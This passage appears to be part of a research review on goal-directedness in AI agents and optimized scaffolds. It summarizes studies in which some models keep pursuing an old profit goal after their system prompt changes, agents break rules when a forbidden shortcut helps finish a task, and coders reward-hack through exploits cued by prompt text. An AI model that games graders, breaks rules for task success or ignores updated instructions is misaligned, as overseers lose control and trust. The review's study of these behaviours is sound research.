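In a related test, Menon and colleagues had models maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for minimal emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This persistence is evidence of habit, but a model that switches may only be following new instructions. The same caution applies to the robot experiment in *Hyperagents*, which also gave a system a new objective in its task description.

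Two studies come close to blocking a model's usual method of reaching a goal. In one, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and observed whether they rebuilt it. The models' willingness to rebuild mostly matched their goal-directedness on the other tasks. But rebuilding uses the same method as before, so this tests persistence more than flexibility.

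*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule could help. Violations were rare overall. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or even indispensable, increased them more than raising the task's stakes did. One would expect this if agents break rules because it helps them finish, so it is some evidence of goal pursuit within a task. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

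New tasks are by far the most common test, but researchers usually choose ones where the learned rules still work. Hu and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the role from coder to planner, so the source had to express its exploit in a different form. They didn't test whether a source would invent a new exploit if the known ones stopped working. Their strict grader blocks all three known exploits, but they used it only for auditing, and a new exploit would not count as a hack under their definition.

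Removing the cue has given the clearest results. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the description of a hack from optimized prompts, hacking generally fell. When Hu and colleagues used a clean planner, which removed the cue from the coders' instructions, no coder hacked more than 1% of problems. In both cases, most of the hacking depended on removable text, which favours a fitted rule. None of these studies ran all four tests on the same optimized system.

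### Before and after optimization

The most direct evidence would come from measuring a scaffold's coherence before and after an outer optimizer changes it. No published study appears to have done this. Some studies, including the AFlow experiment, have compared safety this way. Gringras also cites Rosser and Foerster, who used evolutionary search to find multi-agent scaffolds and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. These comparisons show that optimizing a scaffold can greatly change how safely it behaves, for better or worse, but refusing more or fewer requests doesn't make a system's choices more consistent.

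*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) contains the closest experiment on goal pursuit, but it measures only the share of tasks solved. It compares an original scaffold with versions produced by two optimizers. Both optimizers raised the success rate on the training tasks of five benchmarks, but in every case the success rate was lower on held-out tasks than on training tasks. The researchers then replaced the model inside the scaffolds with one that writes longer replies. In one setting, the success rate of the simpler optimizer's scaffold was then 11 percentage points lower than that of the original scaffold.

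The other optimized scaffold put its entire scratchpad into the prompt at every turn. That worked with the original model, which wrote short notes. With the new model at its highest reasoning effort, the scaffold returned no answer on 99 of 372 tasks. The optimizer had found a rule that suited one model's writing style, and the scaffold didn't adjust when the notes became too long.
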